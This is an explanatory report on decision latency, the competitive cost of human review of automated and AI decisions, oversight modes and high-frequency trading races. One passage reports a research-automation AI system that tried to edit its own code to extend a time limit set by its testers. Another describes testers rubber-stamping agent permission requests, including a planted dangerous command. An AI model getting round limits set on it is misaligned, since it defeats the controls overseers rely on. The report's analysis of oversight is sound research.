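# Decision speed and the competitive cost of human review

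## What decision latency is and why it is said to push humans out

Decision latency is the time between information becoming available and a decision on it taking effect. A bank may take weeks to answer a mortgage application, while a trading program can buy a share in a fraction of a second. Computers long ago shortened the time calculation takes. AI agents, which are programs that take a goal in plain language, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan with software tools, now also shorten the time taken by reading, drafting and judging. If a person still has to check the result before it takes effect, that check can become the longest part of the process.

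Some writers on AI conclude from this that an organisation that waits for a person will act later than a rival that does not, and will fall further behind until it drops the check or fails. If they are right about most fields, people will lose control of important decisions even where nobody wants to give it up. The problem is much smaller if they are right only about a few very fast fields, and engineers may already know how to handle it there.

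Suppose a couple looking for a flat to rent have given a software agent their papers and told it to watch the listings. A suitable flat appears at 9:00, and the agent has an application ready within seconds. The couple want to read the listing before the agent applies, but neither of them looks at a phone until 12:30. Reading takes ten minutes, and the landlord receives the application at 12:40, having already let the flat at 11:00.

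The decision latency here was three hours and forty minutes. Nearly all of it was review time, the time a person adds by checking the decision, including the wait for that person. The decision window, the time within which a decision must take effect to keep most of its value, was two hours. The couple lost the flat because of the delay, but an alert on the phone would have saved it, since ten minutes of reading would have fitted easily into the window. A decision is latency-bound only when its window is shorter than the shortest useful human review, so this one was not latency-bound.

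Now suppose that a dozen other flat-hunters have agents that apply the moment a listing appears, and that the landlord takes the first good application. The couple then have only seconds to apply, which is too little time for a person to read anything. The decision has become latency-bound, even though the couple read as quickly as before.

### Four places for a person to stand

The couple used prior approval, in which a person must approve each action before it happens. Engineers often call this "human in the loop", and it adds the full review time to the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

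Under supervised operation ("human on the loop"), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The work no longer waits for the reviewer, as it does under prior approval, so slow review reduces the organisation's control instead of delaying the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which covers AI companies' use of agents in their own work, examines how long staff take to review and patch a problem after an automatic monitor has correctly flagged it. The agents keep working at machine speed until someone steps in, so the paper treats this interval as a temporary and unintended handover of control, in which a couple of hours could have severe consequences.

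People can also set an ex ante limit, which restricts in advance what an automated system may do. Examples are a spending cap or a list of files the system may not touch. Such a limit need not delay the system when it acts, but it must actually constrain the system. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which Sakana AI was testing a system for automating research. When experiments ran past the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

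The last place for human review is an ex post audit, in which people with the power to correct, reverse or punish examine automated decisions after they have taken effect. This adds no delay either, but it helps the person affected only if someone can still undo the harm.

Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, sort oversight in much the same way, into steering before an agent acts, monitoring while it acts and auditing afterwards. They say all three are necessary and each has its own limits. They accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action, but they worry that an alternative such as a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done.

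How much the speed argument matters depends on whether oversight that adds no delay can replace oversight that does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) doubts that it can. The paper argues that people have to judge what an agent is doing while it runs, because reviewing outputs misses some kinds of error and testing beforehand cannot cover an agent whose possible sequences of action nobody can list. This is a good argument against relying on output checks and tests, but a weaker one against relying on hard limits, since a spending cap restricts the loss whether or not anyone foresaw the mistake.

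### The broad claim

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence over society without machines suddenly seizing power. They argue that economies and states serve human interests today partly because neither can run without human work and judgement. Once AI supplied both on better terms, that dependence would end and people would lose much of their leverage.

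Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and resource allocation. Companies that keep strict human oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage", possibly to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Close supervision of AI labour may not work in any case, because that labour will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". They argue that countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation might likewise fall behind countries that give AI more power. In the extreme case, a state might come to bypass human input as a source of error or delay. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because decision-makers who resist the competitive pressure lose their place to others who do not.

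Speed is only one part of this argument. "Better and faster" also concerns the quality of decisions, and "fast, large and complex" also concerns volume and comprehension. The paper's neighbouring points about scale and regulation are mostly about cost. AI systems can be deployed in any number for the price of the computing, they work around the clock, and they don't require the minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions that human staff do.

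One way to separate latency from the other disadvantages of human review is to imagine that the market stood still whenever a person checked a decision, so that no rival could gain on the firm. Delay would then do no harm, but the firm would still pay the reviewer's salary. If its systems produced ten thousand decisions a day, it would still be limited by its review capacity, the number of cases per hour that the available reviewers can check properly. A reviewer with worse judgement than the system would still do damage by overruling it. Any disadvantage that remained would have a cause other than latency and would call for different remedies. Hiring more reviewers, for example, relieves a shortage of capacity but doesn't help when a decision must be made within two seconds.

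*Gradual Disempowerment* does not separate these strands, and it hardly needs to for its purpose, since any of them could push people out. But this means the paper is not evidence about delay specifically. Its passage on competitive pressure is a forecast about companies in general and gives no figure for what an hour or a day of review costs any of them.

### The narrow claim

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view of speed in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They grant that people are slow and that in chess, a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think human speed limits are "irrelevant in most areas", because most work, unlike chess, requires neither high-speed sequential calculation nor fast reactions. For the few real tasks that do, such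 as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts, and people keep control of the system as a whole. In their view, decisions that depend on speed are rare, and well-designed limits set in advance can handle most of them.

The reactor example is persuasive about reaction times, but the couple looking for a flat lost it over a morning, not because their reactions were slow. A decision can leave ample time for thought and still lose value every hour it waits in someone's inbox, and the reactor example doesn't show how often that happens. "Most areas" also doesn't mean most decisions or most money, since a handful of fields could account for a large share of what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they offer no count.

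They also exclude military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The narrow claim therefore doesn't cover missile defence, which can't serve as a counterexample and may still be a reason for concern. Kulveit and colleagues do include defence, so part of the apparent disagreement is a difference in scope.

There is real disagreement about competition between companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats a race to the bottom on safety as a familiar problem that steamboats, mines and meatpacking all went through. Such races happen when firms can push the cost of poor safety onto others, and they end when regulators make the firms bear it. The essay predicts that any AI races will stay within particular sectors. Its main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its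 licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example shows that care can pay for itself, so the competitive penalty has to mean what an organisation loses to rivals by reviewing, minus what the review saves it. But it is weak evidence about delay, because nobody at Waymo approves each steering decision. The companies differed in how carefully they put cars on the road, which adds no latency to individual decisions.

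### Where the two sides agree

Narayanan and Kapoor are about as pessimistic as Kulveit and colleagues about requiring a person to review and approve every action in advance. They write that this requirement removes most of the benefit of automation, and that in most scenarios it either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to "a less safe solution". They call it an extreme form of oversight and look instead to the wide middle ground of auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers and least privilege. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues on whether anything effective takes the place of prior approval.

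There is already evidence that human approval can become a rubber stamp. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for a product change. From August 2026, an automatic check that blocks risky commands replaced approval of each action as the default for most individual and team subscribers.

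These figures measure inattention rather than delay. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, likewise said that reviewers soon stop attending to what they are approving, The Next Web reported in June 2026. It isn't clear that giving reviewers more time would help. Asking them to review plans might, since the same Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted before starting work. People who approve single commands without much thought still seem to exercise judgement over the overall task, and they can do that once, at the beginning, without delaying every step.

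People seem to give agents more autonomy mainly because the agents are better and more convenient, rather than because rivals are faster. Anthropic found that among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same research, attributes the gradual rise in autonomy to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. Competition may have contributed indirectly to this move from prior approval to supervised operation.

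Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their position without changing it on this point. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduced the thesis to a causal chain: benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many places to intervene, and many of the limits on AI's power are and should be external to the systems themselves. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation and set out its worldview in four theses. They now put more weight on how far AI may transform society and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. None of the four theses concerns decision speed or human approval, so the 2025 claim stands. If anything, they have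 become less patient with slow procedures. They identify clinical trials, which take years, as a bottleneck and want to ask whether drug testing can become faster.

Neither camp has measured what it asserts about speed. Choosing between them would require knowing in which fields delay itself is a disadvantage, leaving aside wages, volume and quality of judgement. It would also require knowing how common such time-sensitive decisions are among the decisions that matter, and whether they are becoming more common, as they did for the couple when other people's agents began applying within seconds.

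## When a delay costs more than the review is worth

A lender that has a person check every loan pays for the check in wages, and pays again if borrowers go elsewhere while they wait. In return it avoids some bad loans. Whether the check leaves the lender worse off than its rivals depends on all three amounts, and a simple model keeps them apart. The model is this report's own, although most of its parts are standard:

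competitive penalty = L(t) + c − s·e·h·r(t)

Here t is the review time, L(t) is what the organisation loses by acting that much later, and c is the labour cost of the review. The remaining term is what the review saves the organisation. A fraction e of unreviewed decisions are wrong, each does harm h on average, and a review of length t catches a fraction r(t) of them. The organisation bears a share s of the harm, and customers, taxpayers or bystanders bear the rest. The organisation would do better without the review if the penalty is positive, but gains by reviewing if it is negative, even against rivals that don't review.

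*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses a similar calculation to decide when a person should check an item that software has extracted from a financial document. Review is worthwhile if the expected loss from accepting the item unseen exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected loss from errors the reviewer would miss. The rule leaves out delay, which the paper mentions only as a possible refinement, and harm to anyone outside the firm. It therefore can't be used to distinguish a firm that drops review because it is slow from one that drops it because the mistakes harm others.

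### Three shapes of delay loss

*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) defines the cost of delay as the difference between the expected value of the best action now and that of the best action later. Its examples come from trauma care and NASA's Mission Control, where this difference can grow quickly.

In the simplest case, L(t) grows steadily. A landlord with an empty shop loses one day's rent for each day spent choosing a tenant, so L(t) is the daily rent times the number of days. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, also use an exponential version, in which the value shrinks by the same proportion in each period. They built a program called Protos that compares the benefit of further analysis with the harm of making a patient wait. In a simulated case of a possible life-threatening breathing problem, Protos stopped analysing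 after 20 seconds because more analysis was no longer worth the delay. When they made the delay less harmful, Protos continued for 40 seconds, which was long enough to settle the choice of treatment.

A deadline works differently. *Time/Utility Functions*, a text on real-time computing, describes a hard deadline as a step: an action has its full value up to a certain moment and none afterwards. If a tender closes at noon on Friday, a review that ends on Thursday does no harm, but finishing on Friday afternoon means losing the whole contract. The exact deadline is often unknown, so Horvitz and Seiver represent it with a probability distribution. Over many similar decisions, the result can look like steady decay. For example, a lender that loses one in a hundred waiting borrowers each day loses about 1% of its margin per day, even though each borrower either stays or leaves.

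In a race, the prize goes to whoever is first, so L(t) is zero while the organisation is ahead of its fastest rival and the whole prize after that. The effect is like a deadline that a rival sets and can bring forward. If one competitor stops reviewing, all the others have less time, as happened to the couple looking for a flat when other people's agents began to apply within seconds. The landlord's lost rent, by contrast, doesn't depend on how quickly other landlords choose their tenants, and the tender closes on Friday even if every other bidder finished on Monday.

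Real markets mix these shapes. If borrowers leave because another lender answered sooner, what looks like steady decay is many small races, and the daily loss will rise as rivals get faster. A firm's estimate of the cost of delay from last year may therefore be too low now.

A small delay does not always decide a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues) models two firms that cannot both profit if both keep doing research. If the firm that started later can never overtake, it gives up at once, however small the other's head start. If the research has two stages, the later firm may get lucky in the first and jump ahead, so competing may be worthwhile. By analogy, an hour of review should matter most where speed alone separates the competitors, and less where quality or luck can still change their order.

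### A trading race and a loan

When a trading program spots an out-of-date price, the firm has to act on it before its competitors do. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found that such races on the London Stock Exchange were worth roughly 2 pounds each on average, and that the winner usually led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Any human review would lose the race, and cheaper or quicker reviewers wouldn't help, because even the quickest person is far too slow.

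The firm must therefore trade without review or stay out, and staying out is sometimes the right choice. If one order in ten million went badly wrong and cost the firm 50 million pounds, the average loss would be 5 pounds per order, which is more than the prize. The firm would then have to limit the possible loss in advance or stay out of the race.

Suppose a lender expects to earn a margin of 2,000 pounds on a loan. A review takes one day, which loses 1% of the margin, or 20 pounds, and costs 40 pounds in labour. Without review, 2% of loans are mistakes that cost 10,000 pounds each, an expected loss of 200 pounds per loan. The reviewer catches half of these mistakes, which saves an average of 100 pounds per loan. Since the review costs 60 pounds in total, it leaves the lender 40 pounds better off.

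Suppose next that a public guarantee covers half the loss on every bad loan. The review still takes a day and prevents just as much harm, but it now saves the lender only 50 pounds, so the lender loses 10 pounds on each review. The other half of the savings goes to taxpayers, so the review is still worth 40 pounds to them and the lender together. If the lender stopped reviewing and approved loans in seconds, an observer could easily but wrongly conclude that the market had become too fast for people.

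The same figures with other changes give these results, in pounds per loan:

| Case | Delay | Labour | Harm the lender avoids | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender bears all the harm | 20 | 40 | 100 | gains 40 |
| Lender bears half the harm | 20 | 40 | 50 | loses 10 |
| Lender bears half, but the review takes one hour in all | about 1 | 40 | 50 | gains about 9 |
| Lender bears all, but the system makes half as many errors | 20 | 40 | 50 | loses 10 |

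Once the guarantee has brought the cost and benefit of a review close together, the 20 pounds for the lost day are enough to make the review not worth doing. The lender would go back to reviewing if someone read each file as soon as it arrived. Forty pounds pays for perhaps an hour of work, so most of the day is spent waiting. The lender could remove that wait by keeping a reviewer free, without asking anyone to read faster.

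When the system makes half as many errors, the lender also loses 10 pounds by reviewing, this time because the review costs 60 pounds and prevents only 50 pounds of harm in total. Dropping the review is therefore sensible for everyone. Competition on speed does not cause this result, which will become more common as AI systems improve.

Strong competition on speed would still make review unprofitable. A lender that bears all the harm can afford to lose 60 pounds to delay, or 3% of its margin. If noticeably more than three borrowers in a hundred took a rival's offer while they waited, the delay would cost the lender more than the review saved. A lender that bears half the harm can afford to lose only 10 pounds, or one borrower in two hundred. Shifting harm to others therefore makes it much more likely that a small delay will make review unprofitable.

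### How much a check catches

The loan example assumes that the reviewer catches half of the errors, but r(t) depends on how long the reviewer looks, and the reviewer usually finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects, r(t) = 1 − exp(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds about 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. r(t) increases only while the reviewer is looking, but L(t) grows just as much while the file sits unread.

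Lijo uses this to work out when checking is worth the worker's time. Suppose again that κ is five minutes, that an error takes ten minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and that it leads to ten hours of lost time if the worker misses it. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. At an error rate of 2%, the best check lasts a little over four minutes. As the system improves, a worker who knows its error rate spends less time checking and misses as many errors as before, until the rate falls below 0.85% and the worker stops checking. The exact result depends on the search formula, but in any similar model, workers will tend to shorten their reviews before they stop reviewing entirely.

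Lijo notes that the harm from a missed error often falls on someone other than the worker. In this model, leaving aside the cost of repairs, a worker who bears half the harm shortens the check by the time it takes to find half the errors. A worker who bears only part of the harm may therefore do a shallow review rather than none, and an outsider who only asks whether a person signed off would not notice.

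The calculation also requires knowing the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond less sharply, but overconfidence in a system would make review look worthless to them too.

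Reviewers also make mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which studies when a program should pass a case to a person, includes the reviewer's expected errors in the cost of asking. In the penalty formula, r(t) should likewise be the errors reviewers correct minus the errors they add, which is negative if they add more than they correct.

The value of the same kind of check varies widely between settings. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, examined 46 articles on having a second person read medical images. The two readings differed in 0.4% to 22% of cases, depending on the setting. Not every disagreement is an error, but a hospital at the top of that range has far more to gain from a second reading than one at the bottom, even if the wait is the same.

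### What a person can do in the time available

How short a useful review can be depends on what the person has to do. Decision windows fall roughly into four classes.

| Decision window | What a person can do before the decision takes effect |
|---|---|
| Under a second | React to an expected signal, without judging it |
| Seconds to minutes | Stop or take over a process; with several minutes, check one routine case |
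| Hours to days | Read a piece of work in full, ask questions, get a second opinion |
| Weeks or more | Gather new evidence, consult outsiders, hold a hearing |

Human reaction time limits how fast a review can be. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays. They had practised, they knew what was coming, and there was only one possible response. A person who had to decide whether to press the button would need longer, so decisions with windows under a second are, in practice, latency-bound. Under supervised operation, the supervisor can't intervene in time to change an individual decision at this speed either, but can still stop later ones.

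The best evidence on decisions that must be made within a few seconds comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 articles on such handovers. They cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A minority of drivers are much slower than the rest, so a car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little.

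A driver can also start steering before being ready to make a good decision. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which they understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds. These drivers were already at the wheel, doing something they had done for years. An operator who has to find out what an unfamiliar system is doing will probably need more time. However, Liang and colleagues find that takeovers get worse again when the warning is unnecessarily long, and one study they cite suggests that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

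Checking a document or an image takes minutes, even for an expert. Radiologists in a British lung cancer screening trial averaged 7.0 to 12.4 minutes per case when they read scans alone, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*. With a trained radiographer's reading to help them, they averaged 6.2 to 8.6 minutes.

When a debt collector sues in Los Angeles and the defendant doesn't respond, court attorneys spend about four minutes checking more than a dozen legal requirements before a judge can grant a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the judgment had been granted, with files averaging about 55 pages, and found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented it. The law students who examined the cases took 14.1 minutes per case. The audit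 covered only granted judgments, so it doesn't show how many bad claims the attorneys had stopped, but four minutes was clearly too short to stop all of them. The harm from a wrongful judgment also falls on the defendant rather than the court.

Worledge and colleagues also had 66 law students review such cases, some with an AI assistant that pointed to the relevant passages in the file. Those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. Better tools can therefore shorten the time a useful review takes and let people review some decisions that would otherwise be too fast for them, though not decisions that must be made within two seconds.

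Longer pieces of work take hours to review. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of work by an AI model, at a cost of $86. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times, however quickly the model works. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a widening gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result, because the first falls with the price of computing while the second depends on human time. Review therefore becomes a growing share of both the cost and the delay. But a 109-minute review fits easily into a one-day window if the expert can start soon. An expert with other cases waiting has a further reason to be brief, and *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay to those cases against each minute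 of review.

An organisation with weeks to decide has time for almost any kind of review, but a long one may cost more than it saves. The loan loses 1% of its margin per day and would keep 70% of it after a month, so its decision window is several weeks. But a month of deliberation would cost the lender 600 pounds, three times the harm that a perfect review could prevent.

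## High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell securities within millionths of a second of a price change. The cost of delay is easier to measure here than almost anywhere else, because exchanges record when each order arrives and what happened to it.

As recently as the early 2000s, people still handled most financial transactions. Aquilina and colleagues, whose London figures supplied the trading example above, credit the move to electronic markets with clearly reducing the cost of trading. Machines took over because of volume as well as speed. In 2015, traders and the London Stock Exchange exchanged about 150,000 messages a day for each stock, or roughly five a second, which is more than people could have checked even if speed had not mattered.

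### How a race runs

Latency arbitrage means profiting from an out-of-date price when the change is so obvious that traders compete only to act first. Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index trades in New York, where a firm has offered to sell 1,000 shares at $100.00 each. In Chicago, the price of futures on the same index jumps, and each share in the fund is now worth $100.05. Whoever buys the 1,000 shares at the old price gains $50 at the firm's expense.

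Several firms learn of the jump at almost the same moment, and each sends an order to buy at $100.00. The firm that made the offer sends a message to cancel it. Gateways check the messages and pass them to a sequencer, which puts them in a single line. A program called the matching engine then processes them one at a time. If a buy order is first in line, its sender gets the shares and everyone else, including the owner of the offer, is told they were too late. If the cancellation is first, nobody gets the shares.

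None of the firms has private information. The profit exists because the exchange must put one message first, even if all the firms react at the same instant with the same equipment.

### Why competition does not remove the profit

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this design for the race and model its effects. In a simplified version of their model, N firms are equally fast. One posts quotes, and the other N − 1 try to hit those quotes when they become stale. Let A be the total value of the stale quotes on an average day. Each firm wins one race in N, so each of the attackers expects to earn A/N. The firm that posts the quotes loses A(N − 1)/N to the attackers. It also earns an amount R from ordinary investors through the spread, the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. Since firms can choose either role, both must pay equally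 well:

R − A(N − 1)/N = A/N, and therefore R = A

Investors thus pay the full value of stale quotes through the spread, however many firms compete and however fast they are. If stale quotes are worth 1,000 pounds a day, five firms expect to earn 200 pounds each and ten firms expect 100 pounds each, but investors pay 1,000 pounds in both cases. Each firm still has good reason to buy faster equipment, because a firm slightly faster than the others would win every race. Once they have all bought it, each firm has paid for the equipment but has the same chance of winning as before.

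Budish and colleagues found in trading data that competition shortened the time in which a trader could exploit price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, but did not remove the profit. They valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

In the model, a slow firm can lose every race and stay in business if it can pass on the cost. A firm that never cancels in time loses A rather than A(N − 1)/N, so it breaks even when R = A. It earns nothing from being fast, but it can keep posting quotes because the spread covers its losses. Such a firm still uses computers, so the result does not show that a human trader could survive.

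### What the London data show

Ordinary market data record trades but not failed attempts to trade, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues therefore obtained the exchange's full message traffic for the shares in the FTSE 350 index, about 2.2 billion messages over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The first two messages also had to arrive so close together that the second could not be a response to the first. The limit was usually a couple of hundred microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

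The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner usually beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, but a minority of races with much wider gaps raised the average to 79. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because the gateways' processing times varied slightly at random.

A day's races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for about 22% of the trading volume. A person takes about as long to press a button in response to an expected signal as five days of these races lasted.

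Six firms won 82% of the races, and the losers were usually among the same six, as one would expect if they were about equally fast. In about 90% of races someone hit the stale quote, and in the rest its owner cancelled in time. Firms outside the top six had posted 58% of the quotes that others hit in races, so slower firms stayed in the market and bore losses, much as in the model.

The average race was worth 2 pounds, and one at the 90th percentile was worth only about 7. Aquilina and colleagues found that the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races, judging by the price one second later. There were about 71,000 races a day across all the shares, worth some 140,000 pounds in total. These decisions depend on speed about as much as any decision could, but each matters very little. Counting the decisions that leave no time for human review would therefore make high-frequency trading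 look far more important than counting the money at stake would.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about 60 million pounds a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, extrapolating from how race profits vary with trading volume and volatility. The global figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It uses nine weeks of data from one exchange and leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. Race profits came to about 0.5 basis points (0.005%) of the value traded, or about 50 pence on a 10,000-pound purchase. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households need not worry about this when saving for retirement, though it adds up for large investors.

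### A dispute over three nanoseconds

At Eurex, a derivatives exchange owned by Deutsche Börse, the leading firms now compete over nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) puts the fastest response its equipment allows at 2,787 nanoseconds. In the most active products, about ten firms respond in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so they are all within 43 nanoseconds of the limit. To keep competition fair, Deutsche Börse matches the lengths of the firms' cables to within 35 centimetres, which keeps differences in signal travel time to within 1.75 nanoseconds.

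Some firms start sending an order before they have received the whole price update they are responding to, and so before they know whether they want to trade. Deutsche Börse calls this speculative triggering. The first bytes of the order reserve a place in line, while the price and quantity in the update may arrive up to 100 nanoseconds later. If the firm then decides not to trade, it changes the order's destination while still sending it, and the exchange's equipment discards the order.

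Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleged that rivals had taken this further by sending millions of malformed fragments a second, so that the beginning of an order was already on its way when an update arrived. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reported that Mosaic put the advantage at 3.2 nanoseconds, in which light travels about a metre. When Mosaic tried the method over ten trading sessions in 2024, its rate of arriving first in German Dax index futures rose from 7% to 28%. It estimated the lost revenue at 75 million euros a year.

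These figures come from one side of a legal dispute. Eurex replied that it permitted the technique within its rules, that its monitoring had found no abuse and that the technique made up a small share of trading. A German court rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds in December 2024, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

A year later, Eurex (2025) announced that such fragments would count towards its message limits from 20 April 2026. In its circular, Eurex confirmed that it had let firms send custom signal patterns "to reduce latency" and had set no specific limits on them. Market participants said the change would end the practice, according to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. Eurex denied that it was introducing a ban. By then, Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested an advantage of up to 6.4 nanoseconds.

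If Mosaic's test is right, being three nanoseconds late can make a firm with no human review miss three-quarters of the races it might have won. Automating the decision let these firms compete but gave none of them a lasting lead, and the pressure to be faster continued long after people had left the process.

### What stays slow in the same firms

People still do the work that comes before an order. They look for patterns in prices, build and test models, decide which markets to enter and set how much the firm is willing to lose. In *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, McMurray describes firms competing for the computing power to train machine-learning models, with some, such as Optiver and Hudson River Trading, setting up AI laboratories. A better model can be worth more than a faster cable, and people have time to build it. Measuring the value of speed also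 takes time, and Mosaic needed ten trading sessions to find out what three nanoseconds were worth.

Trading firms publish little about how long they take to approve a strategy, so it is hard to tell whether competition is shortening that stage too. Faster research tools may well let a firm replace its models more often. But an extra day of testing loses the firm only a day of that model's profits, while having a person check each order would make the firm too slow to beat its competitors to any trade.

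With risk limits, staff can take days to decide how large an order or a position may be, and software then applies the limit to each order. At the London Stock Exchange, the gateways run risk checks on every message before it reaches the matching engine. These checks take time, but every competitor's messages have to go through them, so no firm falls behind by complying. A poor limit or faulty software can still do great damage before anyone reacts, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

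Long-term investors have even less need to hurry. A pension fund that plans to hold a share for ten years can discuss the purchase for two weeks. It may miss a rise in the price, but it may equally avoid a fall. Races between faster traders add about 0.005% to the cost of its trade, which is trivial compared with ten years of returns.

Fast rivals also reduce the reward for slow research, though not the time available for it. Baldauf and Mollner (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, find that faster trading narrows spreads but reduces the production of information. An investor who has discovered something about a company has less time to trade on it before fast firms notice and react, and so earns less from it. The research takes as long as before, and a quicker decision at the end of it would recover little of the lost profit.

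### Auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose to end the race with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second. It then executes all the trades at the single price where supply equals demand, so arriving first within an interval gives a trader no advantage.

In the example of the stale offer at $100.00, the owner now has until the end of the interval to cancel. If the owner doesn't cancel, the firms that want the shares have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $100.05 and leaves them little profit. A lead of 5 microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 20,000. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

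That estimate does not include the drawbacks of the auctions. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) objects that the auctions force traders to wait and leave them unsure whether their orders will go through. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that prices go stale if the interval between auctions is too long, and that speed still brings some reward if it is too short.

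An auction every tenth of a second would put automated firms on an equal footing, but it would not give them time for human review, because a person needs more than twice that long to press a button. A one-minute interval would let a person stop an order, and Ravi Jagannathan of Northwestern University finds that it would also make price crashes much less severe. Anyone who wanted to trade immediately would have to wait, though, and a minute is still little time for a serious judgement about what a company is worth.

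The best test of batch auctions comes from Taiwan, where the stock exchange had run an auction every five seconds throughout the day until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020 (Taipei Times, 2020). If Budish and colleagues are right, the switch should have increased adverse selection, the losses that firms posting quotes incur to better-informed or faster traders. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, find that adverse selection rose substantially and that falls in other trading costs only partly offset this. Trading volume also rose, which they attribute mainly to latency arbitrage.

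Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch. Using Hong Kong for comparison, it reports higher volume, narrower spreads and more stable prices after the change. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with an interest in continuous markets. Using a comparison market is reasonable, though, because the switch came during the Covid-19 sell-off, and a simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effects of the two events. Higher volume is weak evidence of a benefit to investors, since races also produce volume. The Taiwanese evidence supports the claim that continuous trading encourages latency arbitrage, but doesn't establish how much investors lose by it once other costs are counted.

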